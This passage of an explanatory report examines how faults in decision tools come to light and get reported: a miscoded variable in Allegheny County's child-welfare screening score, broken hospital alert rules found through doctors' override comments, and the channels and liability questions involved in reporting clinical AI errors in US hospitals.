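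If Allegheny's staff reasoned in the same way, many errors would have passed without comment. A call that should have scored 19 but showed 12 would have fallen in the range people disregard. Anyone who did notice could blame the tool's lack of context, and that explanation was true often enough to stop them looking for a fault. One Allegheny screener told Hornby Zeller that "the score frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on".

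### Who found the fault, and who reported it

Neither the researchers nor the county explains how the fault was found. Fogliato and colleagues write only that the county discovered it some time after launch. Cheng and Chouldechova say that it was fixed on 1 February 2019 and that screeners were unaware of it. If the fault was there from the start, it lasted two and a half years. It remained after the county replaced the first version of the model in November 2018.

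The researchers and the county don't mention any worker reporting the fault, but screeners did doubt some scores. In early 2017, Hornby Zeller asked 18 of them how often a score seemed inaccurate given what they knew of the family. Two answered "a moderate amount", 13 "occasionally" and three "rarely". Nine said they told a supervisor when this happened, three said they checked the records and one said they contacted the technology staff. Some of these doubts may have come from the fault. Neither Hornby Zeller nor the county describes what the supervisors or technology staff did in response.

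Screeners could more easily diagnose a problem when they could see its cause. A few noticed that scores looked unreliable when a client's identification number appeared twice in a call. The county corrected that problem in November 2016, although Hornby Zeller does not say whether the screeners' comments led to the fix. Screeners could not see the wrong zeros because the tool displayed a score without its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to trust the display and stop checking the records.

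By April 2019, the county had added a way for workers to report scores that seemed wrong or surprising. It did not say when it made the change, so screeners may not have had this channel while the fault lasted. Staff may also fail to report problems even when they have a channel. In late 2017, overloaded staff began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some of the calls they had set aside turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the Department of Human Services wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all".

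### What a central reviewer could have seen

Overriding a wrong score protects one family but leaves the fault in place for the next. It may also prevent the bad outcome that would have prompted an inquiry, so when staff compensated well, there was less reason to look for a fault.

The county reviewed disagreements only when staff overrode a flag. Staff needed no written reason to investigate an unflagged call, at least until November 2018, when the county introduced a default against investigating some low-scoring calls. The review could therefore have caught some of the 41 flags the fault added by mistake, but none of the 1,958 it left out.

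A reviewer who looked at every decision could have compared the scores with what investigators concluded. From December 2016 to November 2018, the county accepted for services 45 percent of investigated families with a flag and 35 percent of those with a low score. The gap is narrow for a tool meant to separate high risk from low. It would have justified checking the model's inputs against the county's records for a few dozen of the low-scoring calls that were investigated, though it doesn't prove a fault, because staff presumably chose the most worrying of those calls to investigate. A reviewer would easily have noticed a zero where the records documented a history, although the county says the software kept too few of its intermediate calculations to make such checks quick.

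Decisions recorded without reasons can also mislead a reviewer. At the same displayed score, staff investigated calls about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than calls about white children, which might have looked like screener bias. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault had inflated white children's scores more often, and the gap fell to 0.2 points once they accounted for the errors. A short note from the screener, such as "shows 12, but two earlier cases on file", would have pointed reviewers to the data, as doctors' override comments did in the hospitals covered in the next section.

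Managers may also treat frequent overrides as a problem with the staff. In April 2019, two months after the repair, the county was considering "a stronger approach" to make staff agree more often with very high and very low scores. The county explained, plausibly, that staff disagreed with high scores because many of the children were older and the allegations did not strike staff as abuse. But if such an approach had been in place during the fault, staff would have had less freedom to investigate families whose scores were far too low.

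## Hospital alerts: broken rules found in doctors' override comments

Screeners in Allegheny could investigate an unflagged call without writing down why, so a reviewer had little information to work with. Many hospital record systems give doctors a box to explain why they dismissed an alert. Researchers in Boston found dozens of faulty alerts by reading these comments.

The alerts in this section follow written rules. A committee or specialist decides each rule's conditions, and an analyst enters them in the software. Investigators can therefore read a suspect rule and see which condition went wrong, which they cannot do with a model that learned its parameters from data. But they still need to hear from the doctor who saw the wrong alert.

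### How a rule fires and how a doctor dismisses it

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. According to *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), the software suggested ordering a thyroid test if a patient's electronic record showed at least a year on amiodarone and no thyroid test in the past year.

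Even a simple rule like this can fail when nobody has edited it. The software identifies the drug by a code number and the test by an entry in a particular field, and someone may change that code or field without updating the rule.

A doctor who disagrees with an alert can override it, usually by picking a reason from a list, and can often add a comment. Hospitals keep these reasons mainly for audits. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cranky comments* that doctors sometimes write as if to a particular person, but the software never sends the message. Such a comment may contain all the information needed for an error report.

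### A silent fault and a noisy one

In November 2009, the code for amiodarone in the Brigham's system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still saw the alert. The alert failed only for patients who started the drug after the change, and they would not have qualified for it for a year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell too slowly for anyone to notice.

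Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients during a demonstration to outsiders. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear, though one patient could account for several. Doctors are unlikely to report a missing alert because nothing on the screen looks wrong, and they cannot leave an override comment on an alert they never see.

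The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had malfunctioned for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and someone had later removed them. Neither change was in the log that staff kept by hand.

Another fault affected a rule that suggested antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The rule relied on a separate service to list the drugs in that class. After a server restart, the service began returning an empty list, so doctors saw the suggestion even for patients already on aspirin. They started reporting the wrong suggestions almost immediately, though they couldn't see the service that caused them. The fault still lasted 19 days and produced about 69,600 unnecessary alerts.

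Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, who had responded to a mailing-list request. Twenty-seven had experienced a malfunction, and 24 had learned of at least one from users. At the Brigham, users often knew about a fault while the software developers and safety leaders did not.

### What the irritated comments revealed

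A student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent organisation, noticed that some comments sounded angry. Aaron and colleagues then tested whether such comments could be used systematically to find faults. They collected every best practice advisory, a type of alert, that staff saw between May 2015 and March 2017. These alerts came from 282 rules, and the researchers kept the 120 rules that had drawn at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments.

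For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared each with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic. It counted as "not broken, but could be improved" if it had worked as written but ignored something important in the chart. A second reviewer checked each verdict, and the two settled disagreements by discussion.

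They classified 62 rules as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as sound. The 75 malfunctioning rules (broken or improvable) make up 62.5 percent of those examined and 26.6 percent of all 282 active rules. Broken rules alone make up 22 percent of active rules. The true share could be higher, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But a single confirmed misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so a broken rule was not necessarily wrong most of the time.

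Three rules show how much a short comment can tell an investigator.

- One alert warned that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor wrote "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", K being potassium. The reviewers found that the alert misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.
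- Another recommended a beta blocker to patients already taking one. "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" was one reply. The software filed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule had left out.
- A third asked for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" wrote one user, and eye drops do not require the test. The team excluded them, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly, so the complaint was right about a fault that was probably rare.

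Faults like the one with the eye drops occur elsewhere. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a rule mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared.

Each of the three comments from Partners included a fact that a reviewer could check in the chart, which is the strongest of the triggers discussed earlier. They were also very short. The average comment had 25 characters.

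### Finding the bad rules without reading everything

Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that reviewers could start with those most likely to be faulty. The first ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew any comment, and the second by the share of their comments that contained signs of irritation. To build a list of these signs, the researchers started with a few words and punctuation marks, searched for comments containing them, and added other angry expressions they found in those comments.

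The third method used a naive Bayes classifier. A researcher read ten comments per rule and marked those worth investigating. The classifier learned how often each word and pair of neighbouring words appeared in the marked and unmarked comments. It then classified new comments by combining these frequencies as if the words and pairs occurred independently. Each rule's score was the share of its comments that the classifier marked as worth investigating.

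| Ranking method | Malfunctioning rules in the top 10 | In the top 20 | In the top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Random order, on average | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Ranking rules by comment frequency did no better than chance by this measure, and worse than chance in the top 20. Doctors also comment on sound alerts to record why a patient is an exception, so the count includes both complaints and routine documentation.

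In the top 20, the classifier found only one more malfunctioning rule than the word list did, and training it took much more work. Partners began sending its alert team a daily email of every comment, with the irritated ones highlighted, rather than using either method to replace reading. The word list may work less well at other hospitals because the researchers built it from comments by Partners' staff.

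### Two hospital systems that read comments every day

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this routine at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and a similar one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Both added a second feedback channel by displaying a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on each alert. Clicking a face opened a comment window. The software automatically attached the details of the alert and the patient's visit, and the alert team immediately received any written comment by email.

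The two systems collected 2,639 comments through the faces and 623,270 override comments, more than 200 times as many. The override box was already part of dismissing an alert, whereas clicking a face was an extra step. Rubins and colleagues call this a 30-month period, but their dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41 months.

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital physician, an emergency physician, four application coordinators and two data scientists reviewed the override comments. At Vanderbilt, two medical informatics specialists reviewed the feedback with help from doctors who build alerts. Each working day, the reviewers read the previous day's comments and opened patients' charts when necessary. The Mass General Brigham team spent about an hour a day on this and up to another half hour on closer review. Based on the study's dates, the team received roughly 440 override comments per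 working day, so one person reading them all in an hour would have about eight seconds for each.

Rubins and colleagues classified 200 comments, half from each of two channels. Users objected in 19 percent of the comments that the alert had fired wrongly, and in 14 percent that it had reached the wrong person. Another 22 percent only explained a clinical exception, such as a patient going home that day.

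The teams did not investigate frowns without comments, because a frown alone could mean anything from a broken rule to general annoyance with the software. Two thirds of the 6,028 clicks in Boston had no comment.

### What the teams repaired

The fastest repair was to an alert about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, drugs that can interact dangerously with anaesthetics. While preparing a document about the alert, someone changed the rule to fire for every adult so that it would be easier to screenshot, and the change went into the live system by mistake. Frowns and comments arrived within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day afterwards. The same complaint also reached the team through the help desk, but much later.

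A single override comment led to another repair. An alert warned anaesthesiologists that a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, and one user replied that the patient "already received beta blocker". The patient had received carvedilol, which this rule, too, had left out. After the team added it, the alert fired 97 percent less often.

The third case was a set of eight sepsis alerts, which were also written rules. Users complained constantly that their patients did not have sepsis and that they could not tell why the alerts fired. The team rewrote the alerts to display the patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians reportedly thought they were better. Rubins and colleagues do not say how many of the flagged patients had sepsis, so the change may have satisfied clinicians without making the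 alerts more accurate.

In the last case, an alert asked doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team". A user at a small community hospital wrote that the alert was unhelpful. The alert team contacted the user and learned that the hospital had no such teams, so the alert was firing for every patient there. The alert team turned it off at that site with the agreement of the hospital's leaders.

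### Replies, and messages sent to the wrong place

Both teams tried to tell each person who left feedback what they had found and what they would do about it. Rubins and colleagues write that users were often grateful to learn that someone was reading their comments, and that many went on to mention other problems with the record system. This is the teams' own impression, and they did not measure whether people who got a reply reported more often afterwards.

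Users also typed text into the comment box that was meant for someone else. Some entered their passwords, and the Boston team had to add a filter to hide them. Others left clinical instructions. For example, a doctor might write "please discuss with patient" beside an alert about metal implants and MRI scans, although the staff doing the scan would never see it. A hospital that invites comments therefore has to state on the screen who will read them and when.

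### A hospital where the comments were mostly noise

The Boston method would have had much less material to analyze in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors there overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 medication alerts, or 95 percent. To override an alert, they had to choose a reason from a menu, and a prompt then asked them to explain in their own words.

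Doctors typed a comment in 13,461 cases, about 0.3 percent of overrides. Of those comments, 9,158 (68 percent) were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Most of the rest justified the prescription, for instance by citing a consultant's instructions. The reasons doctors chose from the menu were hardly more informative. They chose "no overridden reason selected" in 38 percent of overrides and "physician approved override" in 43 percent.

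Despite the silence, the doctors clearly had faults to report. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts and judged that 61 of them, or 20 percent, should not have appeared under the hospitals' own rules. They sampled rare types of alert almost as heavily as common ones, so 20 percent is not the overall error rate.

The number of alerts may explain part of the difference. Inpatient doctors in Riyadh faced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, and a doctor who made up a dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several at once, whereas Rubins and colleagues left medication warnings out of their study. Comments can be much more common on a single, well-defined alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of one alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, users overrode the alert 742 times and left 98 comments, in some of which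 they disagreed with the recommendation.

The comment rate determines how long a fault can last before a protocol like the one at Partners catches it. Suppose a rule fires 100 times a week and reviewers look at it after ten comments, the cut-off Aaron and colleagues used. At Mass General Brigham, staff commented on about 18 alerts per thousand, so the rule would reach ten comments in five or six weeks. In Riyadh, doctors left about one intelligible comment per thousand alerts, so the same rule would take roughly two years to reach ten.

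A hospital should therefore measure how many intelligible comments it receives before it relies on them. If there are few, requiring text is unlikely to help, since doctors in a hurry can type something meaningless, such as "CCCC". Cutting needless alerts and letting doctors see that someone answers their comments are more promising, though neither study tested whether these steps produce more intelligible comments. The hospital can also check a sample of alerts against patients' charts, as the Saudi pharmacists did, which works even if nobody comments.

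### Screening by counts

A hospital can also look for faulty alerts by counting alerts and overrides. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, between January and June 2023. They left out warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Just 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

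The team plotted each alert's overrides over time and looked for sudden changes of at least twofold in either direction. It also broke the counts down by hospital, department and type of user. Overrides were stable for eight of the 11 alerts and had risen sharply for the other three. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, analysts and managers then discussed why each alert existed and why people dismissed it. The panel attributed four of the eight stable alerts to regulatory requirements. Staff dismissed those four more than 85 percent of the time, but that high rate is weak evidence of an error in their rules.

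The panel did not recognise one of the rising alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. A technical group found no error in its logic and no recent change. Interviews with people at the site responsible for most of the overrides provided the explanation. The rise had coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19. The alert's designers had meant it for infection-control staff, but a later change also sent it to bedside nurses, who thought the task was outside their role. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them. They give no figures on what happened afterwards.

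Daily alert counts and override comments catch different faults. A plot of the counts can reveal that an alert has stopped firing, as it did with the lead test. But a rule that was wrong from the start may fire at a steady rate, and only someone who can compare the alert with the patient can report the error. Ranking alerts by total overrides also puts rarely used rules near the bottom, however wrong they are. Partners monitors counts and comments, along with changes to the rules and to the codes they depend on.

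### What US certification requires

Hospitals can do this only if their software records feedback and lets them extract it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, certifies record systems. Under the HTI-1 regulation, certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, a category separate from predictive tools, and let a limited group of users export that feedback in a form a computer can process, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the minimum contents: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location.

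That list leaves out the data available to the rule at the time and the version of the rule, both of which an investigator needs. The requirement also applies to what the software can do, and does not oblige a hospital to read or answer the comments.

The requirement still stands in early December 2026, but ONC is about to change the criterion that contains it. In October, ONC issued a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

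ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marked the decision-support criterion for revision, not removal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the final rule no longer requires developers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool or manage its risks. Those cuts don't establish whether the revised criterion keeps the feedback clause. A hospital that depends on the export can require it in its contract with the software company.

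## Clinical AI: who hears about an error in an American hospital

The alert teams in Boston and Nashville could open a suspect rule, read it and often correct it themselves, but a hospital that buys an AI model usually can't. Its staff first have to realise that the model played a part in an error, and then someone has to persuade the vendor to act.

In a hypothetical case, a patient writes to her doctor through the hospital's online portal, and an AI tool drafts the reply. The draft tells her to keep taking a blood thinner that another doctor stopped last week. Her doctor skims the draft and sends it. A nurse spots the mistake the next morning and phones the patient, who has come to no harm. The nurse or the doctor could report the error to the hospital's safety-event system, its AI governance team, the vendor, a Patient Safety Organization, the FDA or ECRI. Federal law requires none of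 these reports, but it would require some if the tool were a medical device and the patient had died or suffered a serious injury.

### How often doctors miss the error

Raj Ratwani directs a human factors research centre at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Healthcare Innovation reported him as saying that 75 percent of physicians miss an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. The figure matches the result of a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians had corrected the errors before "sending" the replies.

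The errors were factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians (65 to 75 percent) failed to deal with them adequately, so Ratwani's figure is the top of the range. The sample is also small, so if 15 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent.

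The measure captures what physicians sent, which may differ from what they noticed. Physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65 percent failed to fix the errors, so roughly a fifth or more must have edited a draft and still left its error at least partly in place. A hospital that counted every edited draft as corrected would overestimate how well its doctors were checking. The physicians were fairly confident in the tool, and 75 percent rated the drafts as safe.

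Doctors who fix a draft may see no need to report the error as well, particularly if the fix took a while. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, comparing AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that editing an AI draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

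### Duke: a flag, an inbox and reviewers who know AI

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, some built in-house, some bought and some developed with outside companies. Nicoleta Economou, who directs its AI evaluation and governance program, spoke at the same event as Ratwani. She said Duke's policy is for staff to report safety problems through the hospital's ordinary safety-event system, where Duke was introducing the AI flag described earlier, and to send any other problems to an issues inbox that goes to the AI governance team.

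The inbox is for early signs of trouble that staff might not think of as safety events. Economou's examples include omissions, invented content, bias, disrupted work and over-reliance on a tool. A doctor who finds that a summary tool keeps leaving out old test results may consider this a nuisance and never open a safety form. If ten doctors report it to the inbox, the governance team can see that the tool has a fault.

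In the blood-thinner example, the nurse would file a safety report and tick the flag, which brings in a clinical reviewer who knows AI. The reviewer would need to find out which medication list the tool had received. If the list still included the blood thinner, the fault lay in the record or the data feed. If the list was correct, the tool had failed to use it or had generated false information, and Duke would have to report the error to whoever could change the tool.

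Economou said these reviewers analyse the cause together with the people accountable for the tool "but then make their own determination". That independence matters because a tool's owner may find it easier to blame the user. Staff also don't have to learn a separate reporting system for AI. The main drawback is that reports about one tool can arrive in two places, so someone has to combine them before counting how often it fails. Economou gave no figures for reports through either route, so how many errors they catch is unclear.

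### MedStar: errors that nobody connects with AI

MedStar's safety-event system also lets staff flag that AI may have caused a problem. Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because staff may attribute a safety problem to something other than the AI. In the example, the nurse may see only a message with the doctor's name at the bottom. She would then report that a doctor had given outdated advice about a drug, and leave the AI flag blank.

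Economou similarly noted that patients and frontline staff may not know AI is influencing care. Doctors who do know may still be unable to see what went wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Bettelheim (2026) explains in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the physician may have no way to verify those inputs. Allegheny's screeners had the same difficulty with a score that did not show the family histories behind it.

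Hospitals could take some of this burden off the reporter. If the software marked every message that began as an AI draft, a safety reviewer could check for the mark regardless of what the nurse wrote on the form. The mark would show only that AI was involved, so the reviewer would still need the original draft and its inputs to decide whether AI had caused the error.

Ratwani proposes testing the tools repeatedly instead of waiting for staff to report errors. MedStar is working towards a recurring assessment modelled on one from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. In Leapfrog's test, a hospital enters drug orders for invented patients into its system, and Leapfrog scores how many of the dangerous orders set off a warning. A similar test for the message tool might use 200 invented patients who had recently stopped a drug, and count the replies that told them to keep taking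 it. The hospital could repeat the test after every update.

Such a test can find errors that nobody notices in daily use. It also gives an error rate, which reports can't do because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. But it finds only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and it can miss faults that arise only in live use, as happened with Allegheny's pre-launch test on historical data. A hospital should run the test through its live data connections if it can do so safely, and add a new case whenever a report reveals an error the test missed.

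Published trials cannot yet replace either method. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that compared such systems with usual care or with non-AI software. Only two specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. A hospital that buys one of these tools therefore has little outside evidence on how often its doctors are likely to disagree with it.

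### What the vendor and the hospital must report

Once the hospital's reviewers suspect the tool, they will probably contact the vendor. The vendor's duties depend on whether the law treats its product as a medical device, and as Bettelheim notes, the FDA oversees only software that qualifies as one. Developers generally sell message- and note-drafting software as an administrative aid, outside the device rules. For such software, the hospital's contract largely determines whether the vendor must investigate the blood-thinner error, reply by a certain date or warn other customers.

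When the wrong output comes from a medical device, such as software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, the FDA's Medical Device Reporting regulation (21 CFR Part 803) sets reporting deadlines.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 calendar days | To the FDA within 30 calendar days | To the FDA within 30 calendar days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
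| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 calendar days | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 calendar days | To the manufacturer within 30 calendar days, on the same condition |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Voluntary |
| Individual doctor, nurse or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

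A manufacturer must report an event within five working days if it requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. The FDA lets manufacturers of some devices send malfunction reports in quarterly batches. Nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none.

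The hospital's deadline runs from the day its medical staff learn of the event, even if they tell no one. If a nurse keeps quiet about a death, the hospital can miss its deadline without its managers knowing. The manufacturer's 30-day deadline runs from when any employee becomes aware of a reportable event, so a call to the help desk can start it.

Neither has to prove that the device was at fault. The duty applies if the device "may have caused or contributed to" the death or injury, and the regulation includes user error. If a doctor misread a correct result and the patient died, the hospital might still have to report the death.

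Hospitals need not report near misses, and the manufacturer must report them only after a malfunction, which the regulation defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A model that its maker advertises as finding 90 percent of bleeds can miss one in ten and still meet its specification, so a single missed bleed may not count as a malfunction. If the model began missing 20 percent, that would count, but it would take many cases to show the change, and each hospital might have only a few.

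### FDA reports that don't show whether AI was involved

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues found reports there with missing dates and locations, which make it hard to investigate an event. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat, Ratwani and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI to see whether a reader could tell that AI had contributed to the event.

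The researchers judged that AI had potentially contributed to the event in 108 reports (25 percent). Another 148 (34.5 percent) had too little information to tell. AI may therefore have contributed to between a quarter and 60 percent of the events. The researchers were uncertain even though they knew that every device contained AI. A faulty scanner and a faulty model inside it can produce the same complaint, that the image or measurement was wrong.

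Reports about AI are harder to find without a list of AI devices to start from. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, planned a review of records from the United States, Britain and Australia. For MAUDE, they could use the FDA's own list of AI devices. Australia's database had no search terms for AI, so they planned to search for "software" and sort the results by hand. The British website they intended to search publishes manufacturers' notices about corrective action, not the original reports.

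Kale and colleagues give three general reasons why events involving devices go unreported: people fail to connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is not customary. They expected especially few reports of indirect harm from AI. If software misses a bleed and the patient deteriorates a day later on another ward, the staff there may never learn that software had analyzed the scan.

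### Patient Safety Organizations and ECRI

A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) is a body that the federal government has certified to collect and analyse safety reports from hospitals. Hospitals report to PSOs voluntarily under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act generally keeps the material a hospital prepares for a PSO out of malpractice suits, but this protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record. The Act also forbids a hospital to punish an employee for reporting to a PSO in good faith. A hospital that reports to a PSO must still file any reports the FDA requires.

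In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements include local governance, continued monitoring of the tools, and voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events to independent bodies such as PSOs. Blinded reports leave out details that identify the patient or the hospital. The guidance is voluntary, so it adds no deadline to those in the FDA's regulation. A PSO that received blinded reports from many hospitals could notice a shared fault if the reports still included the tool's name and version.

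ECRI runs a PSO that has gathered more than eight million safety reports. It also runs a separate Problem Reporting Network for faults in medical technology, which dates from 1972. On 25 August 2026, it announced that the network was expanding to AI (ECRI, 2026). The network accepts reports about AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, and about errors caught in time, so the blood-thinner message would qualify on both counts. ECRI also adds each report to its databases, according to its *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. This could help it match the report with a later complaint about the same tool.

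ECRI published a survey with the announcement. The 124 respondents were mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent said they had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

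The survey cannot show how often clinical AI is wrong, because its respondents may not be typical of American hospitals and many of them probably use these tools less than bedside staff do. But safety leaders are among the people who should hear about errors, and about 43 of the 124 couldn't say whether they had come across one. This fits Ratwani's argument that errors are hard to attribute to AI. Respondents most often encountered AI scribes, which draft notes of consultations. Scribes often fall outside the FDA's remit, so its database is a poor place to look for their errors.

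In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that ECRI would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals and was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) also reports that Schabacker advised hospitals buying such devices to decide how they would spot a failure and who would have the authority to switch a device off. A hospital can decide both before it signs a contract, when it has the most leverage over the vendor.

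### Who pays for an error, and who reports it

Vendors have less reason to look for errors if someone else pays for the harm. Ratwani said that contracts for electronic records typically include a hold-harmless clause, which leaves liability with hospitals and clinicians rather than the vendor. He sees the same happening with AI, as states pass rules that put the burden on the organisations that provide care. He wants vendors to share responsibility for the safety problems they contribute to.

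The AMA wants to move more of the liability away from physicians. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who pays for a claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

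In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a product that causes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, because outsiders can have trouble finding flaws in an opaque model. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep evaluating generative AI devices as it does now and to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. Vendors already have some protection in court. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the developer avoided liability because its licence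 left final medical decisions to doctors.

None of these groups offers evidence on how liability affects error reporting. The closest is the AMA's 2025 statement to the federal government that liability concerns make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, which is a different decision from whether to report an error. Still, liability probably discourages reporting. The doctor who sent the blood-thinner message may fear that a report will be read as an admission that she didn't check it. If she alone is responsible, correcting the message and saying nothing may seem safest.

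If the law shielded doctors from liability for AI errors, they would have more reason to report those errors, but also to blame the AI for their own mistakes. Reviewers could tell the AI's errors from the doctors' only if the hospital had kept the AI's original draft. Vendors facing greater liability might fix faults sooner, or be more careful about what they admit to customers in writing. Hospitals also have mixed motives, because a file of earlier complaints helps them press a vendor for a repair but can show that they knew about a fault and kept using the tool.

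Federal law already removes part of this risk. Besides the protection for PSO material, section 519 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars private parties from using a hospital's device report, or a doctor's voluntary one, as evidence in a civil suit unless the reporter knew it contained false information. Doctors who don't know about these rules won't be any more willing to report, so hospitals should explain them on the reporting form.

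The rules about evidence apply in court, so they also do little about blame at work, such as a department head asking a doctor why she sent the draft. ECRI's list of the top ten patient safety concerns for 2026 ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth. According to HIT Consultant, ECRI found that this culture discourages staff from reporting safety concerns and near misses. US aviation deals with a similar fear of blame by letting pilots report in confidence to an agency that neither employs nor disciplines them.

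## Aviation: confidential reports and revised collision warnings

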